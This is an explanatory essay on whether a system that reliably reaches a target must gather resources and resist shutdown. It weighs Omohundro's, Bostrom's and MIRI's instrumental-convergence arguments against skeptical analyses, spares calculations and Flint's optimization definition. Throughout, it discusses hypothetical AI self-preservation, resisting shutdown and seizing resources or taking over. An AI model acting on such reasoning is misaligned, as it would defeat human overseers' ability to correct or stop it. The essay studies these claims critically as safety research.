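# Does robust outcome steering alone imply acquiring resources and resisting shutdown?

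## What is robust outcome steering, and what is it said to imply?

Robust outcome steering, or robust steering for short, is a system's capacity to reach the same outcome from many starting conditions and despite many disturbances. A disturbance is a change in the system or its surroundings that could prevent the outcome. A thermostat steers in this way over a narrow range of conditions, and a strong chess program does so against almost any opponent. Since the late 2000s, researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have argued from this kind of reliability, or something close to it, that a system that steers well enough will tend to gather resources, keep its options open and resist shutdown, whatever outcome it steers towards. It is unclear how much of that conclusion follows from reliability alone, and how much depends on further assumptions about how the system chooses,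 how far ahead it plans, or whether its goal has any limit.

### Steering as behaviour

An ordinary blender does not steer towards an outcome, because the result depends on whoever set it up. It pulps whatever fruit is in the jug, and makes nothing if it is unplugged. A blender that could tip out oranges, crawl to the pantry, fill itself with apples and find a socket would steer, because it would make apple pulp even if its owner left it almost anywhere in the house, in almost any state. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, borrows this example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and says that such a machine "wants" its outcome only in a behaviourist sense, with no claim about what goes on inside it.

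A more neutral word for such a system is "steerer", and the outcome or set of outcomes it reliably reaches is its "target". Neither word implies a mind, beliefs or desires. Calling something a steerer requires specifying a target T, a set of starting conditions S and a set of disturbances D. The system steers robustly over S and D if it ends up in T for most pairings of a starting condition from S with a disturbance from D. Robustness therefore comes in degrees and is relative to the chosen S and D. A thermostat brings a room to 20 degrees from 12 or 17, with the window open or shut, but not if the boiler is broken.

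The chess program Stockfish is a favourite illustration of robust outcome steering. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, uses it in its 2025 essay *The Problem*. Nothing an opponent does will make Stockfish ease off or stop playing to win, but it changes its tactics at once when a move spoils its plan. MIRI calls this goal-oriented behaviour, which it defines as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in much the same way in *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and add that such wanting may or may not come with human-style feelings.

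### Maximizers, optimal policies and satisficers

Discussions of goal-seeking machines often shift from steering to one of three related ideas about how a system chooses, none of which is part of the definition above.

A utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value on one fixed numerical scale. It calculates the expected value of an option *a* by multiplying the value U(*o*) of each possible outcome *o* by its probability given *a*, then adding the results: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) U(*o*). Suppose a full jug of apple pulp is worth 10, half a jug 4 and an empty jug 0. If the choice is between a guaranteed half jug and an even chance of a full or empty one, the maximizer gambles, because the gamble has an expected value of 5 and the half jug is worth only 4. Half the time it ends up with nothing, so an agent can maximize utility without reliably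 reaching any particular outcome. A thermostat reliably reaches its target by comparing two temperatures, without computing expected values.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and an optimal policy does at least as well at the stated objective as any other available rule. Optimality depends on how a rule compares with the alternatives, whereas steering depends on how often the system hits its target. If the objective is the chance of getting apple pulp and the best available rule gives a 30 per cent chance, that rule is optimal but steers badly. A rule that succeeds in 98 conditions out of 100 steers very well, but it is not optimal if another available rule would succeed in 99.

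A satisficer, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, accepts any option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best. A shopper who buys the first decent apples for under two pounds a kilo is satisficing. Whether a satisficer steers depends on the standard. If it accepts only plans with at least a 95 per cent chance of success, it will reach its target nearly every time, provided such plans exist and its estimates are sound, but if it accepts plans with a 20 per cent chance, it may usually fail. The standard also leaves open which of several acceptable plans the satisficer will take, and some of those plans may involve acquiring far more than others.

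### Convergent instrumental goals

The idea that very different goals call for similar means took its modern form in the work of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In the paper's running example, a robot with the goal of playing good chess has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess. It also has a reason to acquire computing power and money for chess tutors, because these would improve its game. A later piece on Omohundro's site, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), extends the same reasoning to breaking into computers and robbing banks.

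In a talk of March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The words "most likely" add a rule of choice that the apple-fetching blender does not need to satisfy. Omohundro then argued that a system able to modify itself would move towards utility maximization, because otherwise it would be open to exploitation. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards. An agent that can inspect its own design has an incentive to remove such flaws, unless doing so would take too many resources, and in the limit it behaves as if it maximized expected utility. These steps lead to Omohundro's conclusions about self-protection and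 the acquisition of space, time, matter and free energy.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) later extended the claim to any system that is trying to accomplish something. Omohundro's examples include committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria, so this is close to a claim about steerers in general. He allows exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

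The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the name and wording that most later writers use for the instrumental convergence thesis, which he formulated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues as a means. The thesis is that attaining any of several instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many kinds of situation, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these values. Bostrom lists self-preservation, the preservation of one's final goals, better cognition, better technology, and resources. Goals of this kind are now called convergent instrumental goals.

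Bostrom's thesis, like Omohundro's, concerns intelligent agents with goals. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize what would serve its goals. The argument for self-preservation also assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future. Even then, the agent need not protect any particular body, since software that can copy itself may lose one machine and keep running on another. Accordingly, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), reads the thesis as a claim about the means that instrumental rationality recommends. Neither founding paper was about steering in general, regardless of mechanism.

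### The argument in four steps

In terms of steering, the argument runs as follows.

1. A steerer reaches its target across varied starting conditions and despite varied disturbances.
2. In most of those conditions, resources, open options and continued operation raise the chance of reaching the target.
3. So the steerer will tend to secure resources, keep its options open and keep itself running.
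4. Shutdown is one more obstacle between the steerer and its target, so the steerer will tend to get round shutdown as it gets round other obstacles.

Over a hundred mornings, the apple-fetching blender might face an empty pantry on ten, a power cut on five, and somebody switching it off before it has finished on another five. Without any preparation, it would produce apple pulp on the other eighty. A store of apples, or a choice of places to find them, would add ten successful mornings. A battery would add five, and a way of staying switched on would add the last five. The battery and the way of staying switched on would help just as much if the target were orange juice or a clean floor, which is why the argument can offer predictions about a system whose target nobody knows.

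MIRI's essay makes the boldest version of the argument. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, then people who get in its way are obstacles just as a wall is, and the persistence that makes the system useful against walls will also work against people. Shutdown is an obstacle for the same reason. MIRI argues that the AI needs no survival instinct to resist it: "it suffices that the AI be highly capable and goal-oriented at all". Since MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour by its results, this is very nearly the claim that capable steering is enough. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, by the same circle of writers, argues that shutdown greatly lowers an AI's odds of achieving its goals, whatever they are, so the AI will look for ways to make shutdown less likely.

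*Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, presents the thesis as a claim about default tendencies, which a special goal or deliberate engineering can override. The thesis also doesn't require a separate desire for resources. The article points out that nearly everyone on an aeroplane has bought a ticket, but it would be a mistake to infer that passengers have a drive to buy tickets, since they bought them to get somewhere.

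### Where further assumptions may enter

Step 2 is about what would help a system, and step 3 is a prediction about what the system will do, so getting from one to the other takes a further premise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides Bostrom's thesis the same way. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Thorstad notes that many arguments from the first claim to the second assume agents that optimize their goals, often by maximizing expected utility. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a paper on how to keep AI systems from blocking their own shutdown, explicitly derives the incentive for self-preservation from expected utility maximization and denies that a built-in instinct is the cause.

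The LessWrong article describes two other ways to make the connection. A system might understand that it is a program and that it achieves more with more computing power. Or, without understanding this, it might do better whenever its programmers happen to add computing power, so that training reinforces the behaviour associated with the gain. The apple-fetching blender could lack both. Its designers might have given it routines for finding apples and sockets, but nothing that would lead it to stockpile supplies.

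An argument that an agent would acquire modest resources does not show that it would acquire unlimited ones. Thorstad calls the stronger claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" and observes that most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank and almost nobody seeks control over humanity. Money and power would be useful to all of them, but other things they value hold them back. Even a small goal may not limit how much an agent acquires. Bostrom imagines an expected utility maximizer whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check and recheck the count, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. According to the LessWrong article, an agent would take only the minimum if its goals fit inside a bounded region, needed only bounded effort and came with a penalty for side effects.

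The choice of conditions can also determine the answer in advance. Steps 1 and 2 refer to "varied" conditions and "most" of them, but someone has to decide which conditions count and how much weight each gets. In the example of the hundred mornings, the machine needs a way to stay switched on only if it is supposed to succeed on the five mornings when it is switched off. If those mornings are excluded, a machine with a store of apples and a battery already reaches its target on all the other ninety-five. Similarly, the conditions under which Stockfish is robust include every legal move but not being unplugged.

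Finally, gathering and guarding things takes time and resources. A store of apples takes up shelf space, and a machine that spends the morning filling it may have no pulp ready by noon. According to the LessWrong article, a strategy has to be compared with the alternatives, not only with doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but a $400 one will too, and it leaves more money for everything else. Bostrom similarly concedes that agents without efficient technology for acquiring or using resources may not benefit from investing further, and where competitors have already taken everything within reach, a latecomer may have nothing left to gather.

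## Does reliability require resources, or only benefit from them?

Step 3 of the argument is an inference from what would help a steerer to what the steerer will do. The inference is not logically valid, since an umbrella would help almost anyone on a rainy day, yet plenty of people leave home without one. Defenders correctly reply that a system cannot be reliable if it neglects what success requires, but much of what would help a system is not required for success.

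### From useful to pursued

Each of Thorstad's three claims is stronger than the one before. Goal Realization is about whether something like money would help an agent achieve a given goal, considered on its own. Goal Pursuit is about what agents will do, and agents usually have several goals at once. Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The stolen money would be as useful to him as earned money, but he objects to what he would have to do to get it. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that agents would seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power. Someone who hopes for a monthly salary is an example of Goal Pursuit, but that hope is not evidence that they want all the money there is.

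A bare steerer is a harder case because the bank example relies on competing values, and the definition of a steerer doesn't include any. Fairness won't restrain a machine with one target and no scruples. The machine might still leave something useful alone, either because it has no mechanism for seeking it, like the apple-fetching blender with no routine for stockpiling, or because getting it would lower the machine's reliability more than having it would raise it.

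### What a reliable system cannot do without

Soares argues, on the defenders' side, that the world keeps interfering with long projects, so a system that reliably completes them has to notice what has gone wrong, deal with it and return to the same target. A system that changed targets at each setback would seldom reach its original one. The same reasoning applies to resources. A lorry that reliably completes long journeys must be getting fuel somehow, because otherwise it would run out on the way. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the similar example of drivers, who have many different destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel sometimes.

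This inference is valid, and it assumes nothing about maximization, foresight or a wish to survive. Suppose that in many conditions a system needs some resource R to reach its target, and that it reaches the target in nearly all conditions. Then R was available in nearly all the conditions where the system needed it. This applies to a thermostat as much as to a planner, since a house that stays at 20 degrees all winter must have a supply of heat.

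But it follows only that R was available, not that the system acquired it. For example, a thermostat depends on gas reaching the boiler, but it did nothing to lay the pipe. The inference also does not extend to things that would help but that the target does not require. On a motorway with a filling station every 30 miles, a spare can of petrol would give a driver a little more security, but her safe arrival is no evidence that she carries one.

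A resource is useful to a steerer if having it raises the chance of reaching the target, even slightly. It is necessary if, without it, that chance would fall below the required standard of reliability. Pursuing a resource means acting to get it. Reliability implies that necessary resources are available when they are needed, but it does not imply that the steerer has every useful resource or pursues any.

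Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish three things that writers on AI call power: control over resources that matter to humanity, being well placed to reach one fixed goal whatever happens, and being well placed to reach many different goals. In their example, two people take a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, that person can still get there. The money lets the plan survive a breakdown, but a second bus five minutes behind would do the same. Levinstein and Rushing accept that a capable planner will usually try to make its plans robust. They think it much less clear that this will lead it to seize resources, because that depends on the goal and on what the planner can already do. For example, someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home hardly needs a contingency plan.

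What is necessary also depends on how long the task lasts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked that a robot can't fetch coffee if it's dead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that survival would then be useful only until the coffee is fetched. Broad goals would call for survival, and other means, on much larger scales and over longer periods.

### How many spares are enough?

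A simple calculation shows how much reserve a given level of reliability requires. A machine has a long job to finish, during which one kind of part keeps failing at random, four times on average. Each failure uses up one spare, and the machine can get no more along the way. If failures are independent and occur at a steady rate, their number *N* follows a Poisson distribution:

P(*N* = *k*) = e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / *k*!

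With *n* spares, the machine finishes if it has *n* or fewer failures, so its chance of finishing is the sum of these probabilities from *k* = 0 to *k* = *n*. Piontek, Owens and colleagues (2024) call this chance the probability of sufficiency in *Supportability Concepts for Crewed Deep Space Exploration*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center. Four spares, the average number needed, give only a 63 per cent chance of finishing.

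| Required chance of finishing | Spares needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 99.9% | 11 |
| 99.99% | 13 |
| 99.9999% | 17 |

Each standard requires a specific, finite number of spares. At 99 per cent, nine are necessary. A tenth is useful, because it would raise the chance of finishing from 99.2 to 99.7 per cent, but the machine meets the standard without it. Someone who knew only that the machine finished 99 jobs in 100 could infer that it had nine spares available, but not that it had ten or a thousand. The average job uses about four spares, so most of the nine usually go unused.

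Engineers make the same calculation for spacecraft. In *Systems Analysis of In-Space Manufacturing Applications for the International Space Station*, Owens and de Weck (2016) used the Poisson model to calculate the spares a crew would need for an 1,100-day round trip to Mars without resupply. Keeping the risk of running out of a critical part to about 1 in 1,000 would take 17,232 kilograms of spares and packaging, and each further tenfold cut in the risk would add about 4,124 kilograms. The crew would have to carry many spares they never used, because nobody knows in advance which parts will fail. Owens and de Weck cite an estimate that this would be true of more than 95 per cent of the spares provided for random failures.

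In harsher conditions, where the machine faces 40 failures on average instead of four, it needs about 55 spares to finish with 99 per cent reliability, and nine would almost never be enough. The reserve grows only about sixfold while the failures grow tenfold, because the number of failures varies less relative to its average when that average is larger.

More varied conditions also increase the resources needed for reliability. Piontek and colleagues calculate that five components, each with a 99 per cent chance of having enough spares, have only about a 95 per cent chance of all having enough. Suppose the machine has five kinds of part, each failing four times on average, and no spare of one kind can replace another. It then needs 53 spares for a 99 per cent chance of having enough of every kind. If one universal spare fitted all five, it would need 31. Flexibility makes a resource with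 many uses attractive, but it also reduces how much the machine has to hold.

Ignorance about the conditions has a similar effect. Owens and de Weck started with a set of spares that gave a risk of 1 in 1,000 on the best estimates of how often each part fails. When they allowed for errors in those estimates, the median risk rose to 27 in 1,000, even though the model, based on space station experience, gave each component an 85 per cent chance of being more reliable than expected. A few parts that fail more often than expected can add more risk than many reliable ones remove.

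These figures give the argument some support, because a machine that had to be robust against almost everything might need an enormous reserve. But the size of the reserve depends on which disturbances the standard covers and how reliably the machine must cope with them, and calling a machine "robust" doesn't specify either. In this model, a finite number of spares is enough to meet any standard short of certainty.

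Adding spares has no stopping point only if the machine must have the highest possible chance of finishing and spares cost nothing. An eighteenth spare then improves on 17, a nineteenth improves on 18, and so on without end, though the improvements soon become minute. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article originally written for Arbital, gives a similar condition. An agent's goals will imply using every joule of energy if, for every plan, another plan uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility. The article's example is an agent that wants to keep a button pressed. After reaching a probability of 0.999..., the agent uses up the mass and energy of one more star to add another nine, because it prefers any increase in probability, however small, to stopping. Being reliable at a stated level, over a stated set of conditions, does not involve this preference.

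### When another spare makes things worse

Spares usually have to be bought or made, then carried and maintained. Some of these burdens reduce the chance of finishing, which the spares are supposed to protect.

Suppose that each spare adds a 1 per cent chance of ruining the job in some other way, perhaps by overloading an axle or catching fire. The chance of finishing is then the chance that the spares suffice, multiplied by 0.99 once for each spare. It rises from 88.4 per cent with seven spares to 90.6 per cent with nine, then falls to 90.2 per cent with ten and 81.8 per cent with 20. The tenth spare adds about half a percentage point to the chance of having enough parts but lowers the chance of avoiding other failures by nearly a full point. So even a machine built to maximise its chance of finishing should stop at nine. No number of spares can now meet a 95 per cent standard. If the added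 risk is only 0.1 per cent per spare, the best number is 11.

Acquiring spares can also use up things that have value elsewhere, even when it doesn't interfere with the job. The *Maintainability, Availability & Operational Readiness Engineering Handbook* weighs the cost of unused parts against the cost of running short, with a naval ship stocking up before a cruise as a typical case. For the machine, the tenth spare changes the outcome only if there are exactly ten failures, which happens about once in 200 jobs. If finishing the job is worth as much as 100 spares, the tenth is worth about half of what it costs, so the sensible number is nine. That number rises to 13 if the job is worth 10,000 spares and to 16 if it is worth a million, so making the job ten thousand times more valuable justifies only seven more spares.

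Making repairs and acquiring resources also take time and attention. Piontek and colleagues treat the crew's working hours as a resource that can run out, like parts, because repairs take time the crew could spend on the mission. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might help in principle, but the AI may not have time to break into other computers to get it. Levinstein and Rushing describe a great mathematician who wants to spend her life proving theorems. She would cross the street for an extra $10 million, but she may not be willing to spend much of her life getting rich.

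The largest drawback of acquiring resources may be conflict with others who want the same resources or object to losing them. Carlsmith illustrates the tradeoff with an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She has to weigh how content she is with her present job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to fail. Carlsmith supposes that she has about a 50% chance of getting away with it, and that she would have to live as a fugitive even if she succeeded.

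A steerer without scruples would not mind the lying, but a failed grab for resources could still make it miss the target. If it already succeeds 99 times in 100, more resources can add at most one success per hundred attempts. A grab that goes disastrously wrong more than once in a hundred times would lower its reliability, even if every successful grab guaranteed the target. A steerer that usually fails may have much more to gain from taking such a risk.

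This protection weakens as the steerer grows more capable. Carlsmith points out that an AI that could take over the world very easily, by many different routes, would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a route that did not violate its scruples. A slight advantage in having taken over might then be enough to make it do so. When resources are easy and safe to acquire, the choice is closer to the case of free spares, but the system must still be one that acts on slight advantages.

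### Holding, obtaining and being supplied

The machine in the example had to carry all its spares from the start. Suppose instead that its job lasts a year and a depot tops up its shelf at the start of every month. Three spares on the shelf are now enough to finish with 99.5 per cent reliability. The machine will still use about four over the year, but it only needs enough on hand for one month's failures.

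The International Space Station works in much this way. Owens and de Weck distinguish a mission's duration, its total length, from its endurance, the time it must go without resupply, and find that endurance drives the need for spares. By 2016 crews had occupied the station continuously for a decade and a half, but supplies typically arrived every three months. They cite estimates that from 2012 to 2020 the station needed more than 13,000 kilograms of spares in orbit, with almost 18,000 kilograms more kept on Earth, ready to launch. The station's reliability depended on both reserves, and more than half of the total was on Earth.

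A system can also make what it needs instead of keeping it in stock. In the Mars study, Owens and de Weck imagined a workshop that could turn raw material into about a third of the kinds of part on board. The required load fell from 17,232 to 12,323 kilograms, not counting the workshop. Like the universal spare, a kilogram of raw material can become whichever of those parts breaks.

According to step 3, a steerer will "secure" resources, a word that covers all these arrangements. They affect other people differently. A stockpile takes things out of other people's reach, while a line of credit or a workshop leaves most things where they are until they are needed, though either can give its owner a good deal of power. A supplier may deliver because of a contract, a habit or someone else's goals, and the steerer may do nothing to cause the deliveries. Levinstein and Rushing imagine an AI that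 calculates the digits of π and needs a steady supply of computer chips. They suggest that, although it could try to capture the factories, it might care more about an economy that keeps making chips, improving them and recovering from setbacks.

Suppliers can fail or refuse, so a steerer that depends on them has a use for a reserve of its own. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the monthly deliveries never start and the machine has to do the whole job with the spares on its shelf. With three spares, its reliability drops to 98.4 per cent, below a 99 per cent standard. A fourth raises it to 99.2 per cent. A less trustworthy supplier would call for a larger reserve. But keeping a slightly larger reserve is much less than controlling the depot, which would bring its own costs and risks. The case for taking control is strongest where no affordable reserve or second supplier would be enough.

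### Keeping options open

Extra options can also serve as a reserve. If a machine must cross a mountain range and each pass is independently open with a probability of 80 per cent, access to three passes lets it cross 99.2 per cent of the time, and access to five raises that above 99.9 per cent. A sixth pass would help slightly, but the machine doesn't need it to meet a fixed standard of 99.9 per cent. If one storm tends to close every pass at once, extra passes add much less reliability, and a snowplough may help more than any of them.

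These are all routes to the same target. Many discussions of power are about something broader, the ability to reach many different targets, most of which a particular steerer doesn't care about. Levinstein and Rushing observe that the president of the United States can do many things other people can't, but would be badly placed to play professional baseball. The office opens many options but gets in the way of others, so whether it would make a plan more robust depends on what the plan is for.

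Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, identifies a case where more options are never a disadvantage. He represents a situation by the set of "lotteries", or probability distributions over outcomes, that the agent could bring about. If situation A offers every lottery that situation B offers and some others, an agent in A can do whatever it would have done in B. Tarsney proves that an expected utility maximizer whose goals we do not know is more likely to choose A than B. But he accepts that real choices rarely, if ever, look like this, because nearly every action closes some possibilities. Thorstad, citing Gallow, mentions that disempowering humans might close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

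Keeping an option open can also mean giving up something that only a commitment would secure. A traveller has to be in another city on Friday. On Monday, she can book a seat on a train that runs 97 per cent of the time. If she waits until Friday, she can take either of two such trains, and the chance that at least one runs is 99.9 per cent, assuming that they fail independently. But there is a 10 per cent chance that both will have sold out by then. Waiting therefore gets her there only about 90 per cent of the time, so booking early is more reliable even though it leaves her with a single train. If the chance of a sell-out were 1 per cent, waiting would succeed 98.9 per cent of the time and would be more reliable than booking early.

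## Does a wide basin of attraction make a system expand?

The drivers, employees and planners in the previous examples could consider getting more than they needed. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time, describes steering without any such choice, because it specifies only which states lead to which. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses this approach to define an "optimizing system", which is very close to a steerer. If reliable steering were enough to make a system gather resources, that tendency should follow from Flint's definition.

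### Flint's definition

Flint begins with a configuration space, the set of all states the system could be in. The system tends to end up in a small part of this space, called the target configuration set. The basin of attraction is a larger set of states around the target from which the system moves towards it. The system must keep heading for the same target after a disturbance on the way. Flint includes everything involved in the process, so a robot and the vase it moves form one system.

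His first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess *x* and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces (*x*² − 2)². With a step size of 0.05, the rule is:

next *x* = *x* − 0.05 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2) = *x*(1.4 − 0.2*x*²)

From a guess of 1, the program moves to 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410 on its way to 1.414. If someone overwrites the current value with 2.5 while the program is running, the next value is 0.375, and the program then climbs back to 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

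With a fixed step size, not every first guess leads to the positive root, although Flint writes that the guess can be any number. Starting at 3 leads to −1.2 and then to the negative root, and starting at 4 leads to ever larger numbers. The unbroken range of guesses around the positive root that lead to it runs from just above 0 to about 2.65. Flint also stresses that every basin has an outer edge like this, beyond which the system no longer moves toward its target.

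He proposes three measures for comparing such systems. Robustness is how many dimensions the system can be disturbed along, and how far, while still reaching its target. A self-driving car may cope with being put down on a different street but not with changes to critical parts of its memory. Duality is the extent to which the system divides into an engine that optimizes and an object that it works on. Retargetability is how easily a microscopic change can give the system a new target while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few memory registers might make the robot put its vase somewhere else, but no comparable change would make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. Alexander Turner later used retargetability in arguments about power-seeking.

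### From a ball to a robot

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system by this definition. The basin is every place in the valley where the ball could start, and the target is the bottom. The ball will still reach the bottom if someone pushes it or changes its speed, but not if they reshape it into a cube.

Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it, so the system withstands more kinds of disturbance than it would with gravity alone. But the robot also adds new weaknesses, since a cut wire can disable it and a single changed sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Shutdown would be another disturbance to the machinery. In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah raised the possibility that more general systems might become robust to it. The robot in the example has no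 means of protecting its wires or its switch.

A satellite in orbit doesn't meet the definition, because a push leaves it in a different orbit with no tendency to return. Neither does a bottle cap, an example Flint takes from Daniel Filan. The cap keeps water in a bottle, but the target and the basin are the same set of states, and a water molecule placed outside the bottle doesn't go back in. In comments that a colleague posted under the essay, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory observed that both verdicts depend on how one describes the system. A satellite can return to its orbit if it has thrusters, and if it has none, drag will eventually bring it down, so it does steer towards becoming scrap on the ground. The satellite with thrusters resists disturbances for years on the fuel it carried at launch, without acquiring any more.

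### The tree

A tree is a harder test, since it does gather resources. Flint imagines one growing in a sealed space 100 metres on each side, with soil below and air above. The target set contains every arrangement in which the tree has reached its maximum size, whatever the pattern of its branches. The basin contains every arrangement with a viable tree, including a seed in the ground. Someone could move the soil, strip leaves or saw off a branch, and the tree would still grow towards full size. If someone cut it down at the base, it would sprout a new trunk. Flint judged in 2020 that no man-made system could gather and use resources so flexibly, or recover from such severe damage.

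Yet the tree stops growing, because the need to transport sugars up and down its trunk limits its height. A full-grown tree still needs light and water, but for upkeep. It gathered material earlier because its target is a large quantity of wood and leaves, which it can't reach without taking that material in. This differs from stockpiling in case something goes wrong.

Defenders of the argument can fairly point out that growth also protects the tree. A boot can kill a seedling but not a mature oak, so the tree withstands more as it approaches its target. The limit on its size comes from physics and biology, not from Flint's definition. The tree is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every robust steerer expands without end, but it doesn't show how many steerers gather resources on the way to their targets, as trees do.

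The tree also needs a source of light, and in a sealed chamber any source eventually runs out, so the tree decays. One reader objected that, strictly speaking, no closed physical system fits the definition, because entropy (roughly, the number of microscopic arrangements a system could be in) tends to increase. A system can settle from many states into few only if it passes disorder to its surroundings, as a tree does when it gives off heat. Flint suggests that the definition could either stipulate an external power source or require the system to move toward its target only up to some time *T*.

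Both amendments leave open how a steerer gets its resources. Under the first, somebody else supplies the energy, and under the second, the system can use the resources it started with if they last until *T*. Flint's choice of boundary makes the definition even less informative about this. When a tree turns carbon dioxide from the air into wood, the carbon moves from one part of the system to another, so the system as a whole acquires nothing. We can say that the tree gathered the carbon only if we treat the tree and the air as separate.

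### Having a wide basin and widening it

A system can have a wide basin of attraction without acting to widen it, as the square-root program shows. If a programmer reduces the step size from 0.05 to 0.01, the safe range roughly doubles, from 2.65 to 5.20. The program then converges more slowly, because each step near the root removes about 16 per cent of the remaining error instead of 80 per cent. The programmer widened the basin, and the new version, though more robust, has no more tendency than the old one to change its own step size.

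Flint's configuration space covers the whole system, so the laws of physics fix the basin, and nothing the system does can alter it. To define expansion, we can separate the machine's condition, *m*, from everything else and let *R*(*m*) be the set of disturbances from which a machine in that condition would recover. A system is robust if *R*(*m*) is large. It expands if its own behaviour keeps taking it to conditions with a larger *R*(*m*), beyond what the target itself requires. A machine that adds batteries, builds copies of itself or takes over its supplier would expand in this sense.

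The definition requires the system to move towards its target, which may not be the safest point in the basin. With a step size of 0.05, the midpoint of the safe range is about 1.32. The program rises from 1.2, passes the midpoint and settles at 1.414, slightly closer to the upper end.

Standard measures of robustness also describe a system as it is. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) lists several, including the smallest shock that can dislodge a system, the time it takes to return, and "basin stability", the share of probable disturbances it recovers from. These measures depend on a chosen probability distribution of disturbances. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) distinguishes robustness, the ability to withstand changes in a system's parameters, from resilience, the ability to reject noise. A marble in a sturdy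 bowl can score well on all of these measures without changing the bowl.

A designer, a learning process or natural selection may well favour stronger protection, but that is a cause additional to the wide basin, and stronger protection has drawbacks. *Self-organized robustness in mean-field interacting systems* (2026) models a very large group of interacting parts that random events repeatedly push into new collective states. It optimizes the feedback that drives the group back to its target, averaged over those events. The optimization penalizes both distance from the target and strong feedback, so the best design balances faster recovery against the strength of the feedback needed to achieve it.

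A reader of Flint's essay objected that anyone can enlarge a basin on paper by adding irrelevant dimensions to the configuration space. Suppose a system gains ten on-off switches that affect nothing and return to "off" at every step. The basin now contains 1,024 times as many states, but the target is no larger and the system behaves as it did before. A basin can therefore be wide only because of how the system is described, and it would be strange if that kind of width led the system to gather resources. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* adds that in an infinite space, the target need not contain fewer states than the basin. A small interval around √2 contains as many numbers as there are positive numbers, so comparing the sizes of the two sets requires something other than counting.

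Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the essay for LessWrong's *2020 Review*, argued that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant, because a system still inside the basin after a disturbance will by definition head for the target. This supports the distinction between the two claims. If a system recovers simply because of where the disturbance left it, recovery doesn't require it to prepare for disturbances or fend them off.

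Kosoy's larger objection was that Flint's definition omits learning. She argued that an agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas Flint's definition also covers bacteria spreading an infection and runaway global warming. *Defining optimization*, a later overview of the problem, accepts that simple attractors (the states a system settles into) count as optimizers, but calls them boring and considers agents more interesting. Omohundro's and Bostrom's founding papers were also about agents, so they relied on more than robust steering.

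Another reader points out that the definition requires a process that unfolds over time, yet a program can find the minimum of a function in one go by solving an equation. This objection has little bearing on expansion because a one-off calculation, whether or not it counts as optimization, has no later stage at which it could use a reserve.

### Avoiding harm without a plan

Some simple systems do more than recover from disturbances. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) studied Lenia, a simulated grid in which each cell's value rises or falls according to the values around it. Certain patterns hold their shape as they travel across the grid, and each is an attractor with its own basin. The study tested four such patterns in ten environments, starting each pattern in 360 directions. The environments contained blank regions, which gave neighbouring cells no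 information and could destroy a pattern on contact.

Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from the blank regions, although nobody had designed a mechanism for this. The turning seems to be a by-product of recovery. When a blank patch disturbs a pattern's right flank, the pattern re-forms facing further left, which often takes it out of danger. Large turns happened only after long recoveries in which the pattern became badly distorted, and the disturbances that caused them were close to the ones that destroyed it. The fourth pattern was so fragile at the front that contact usually destroyed it.

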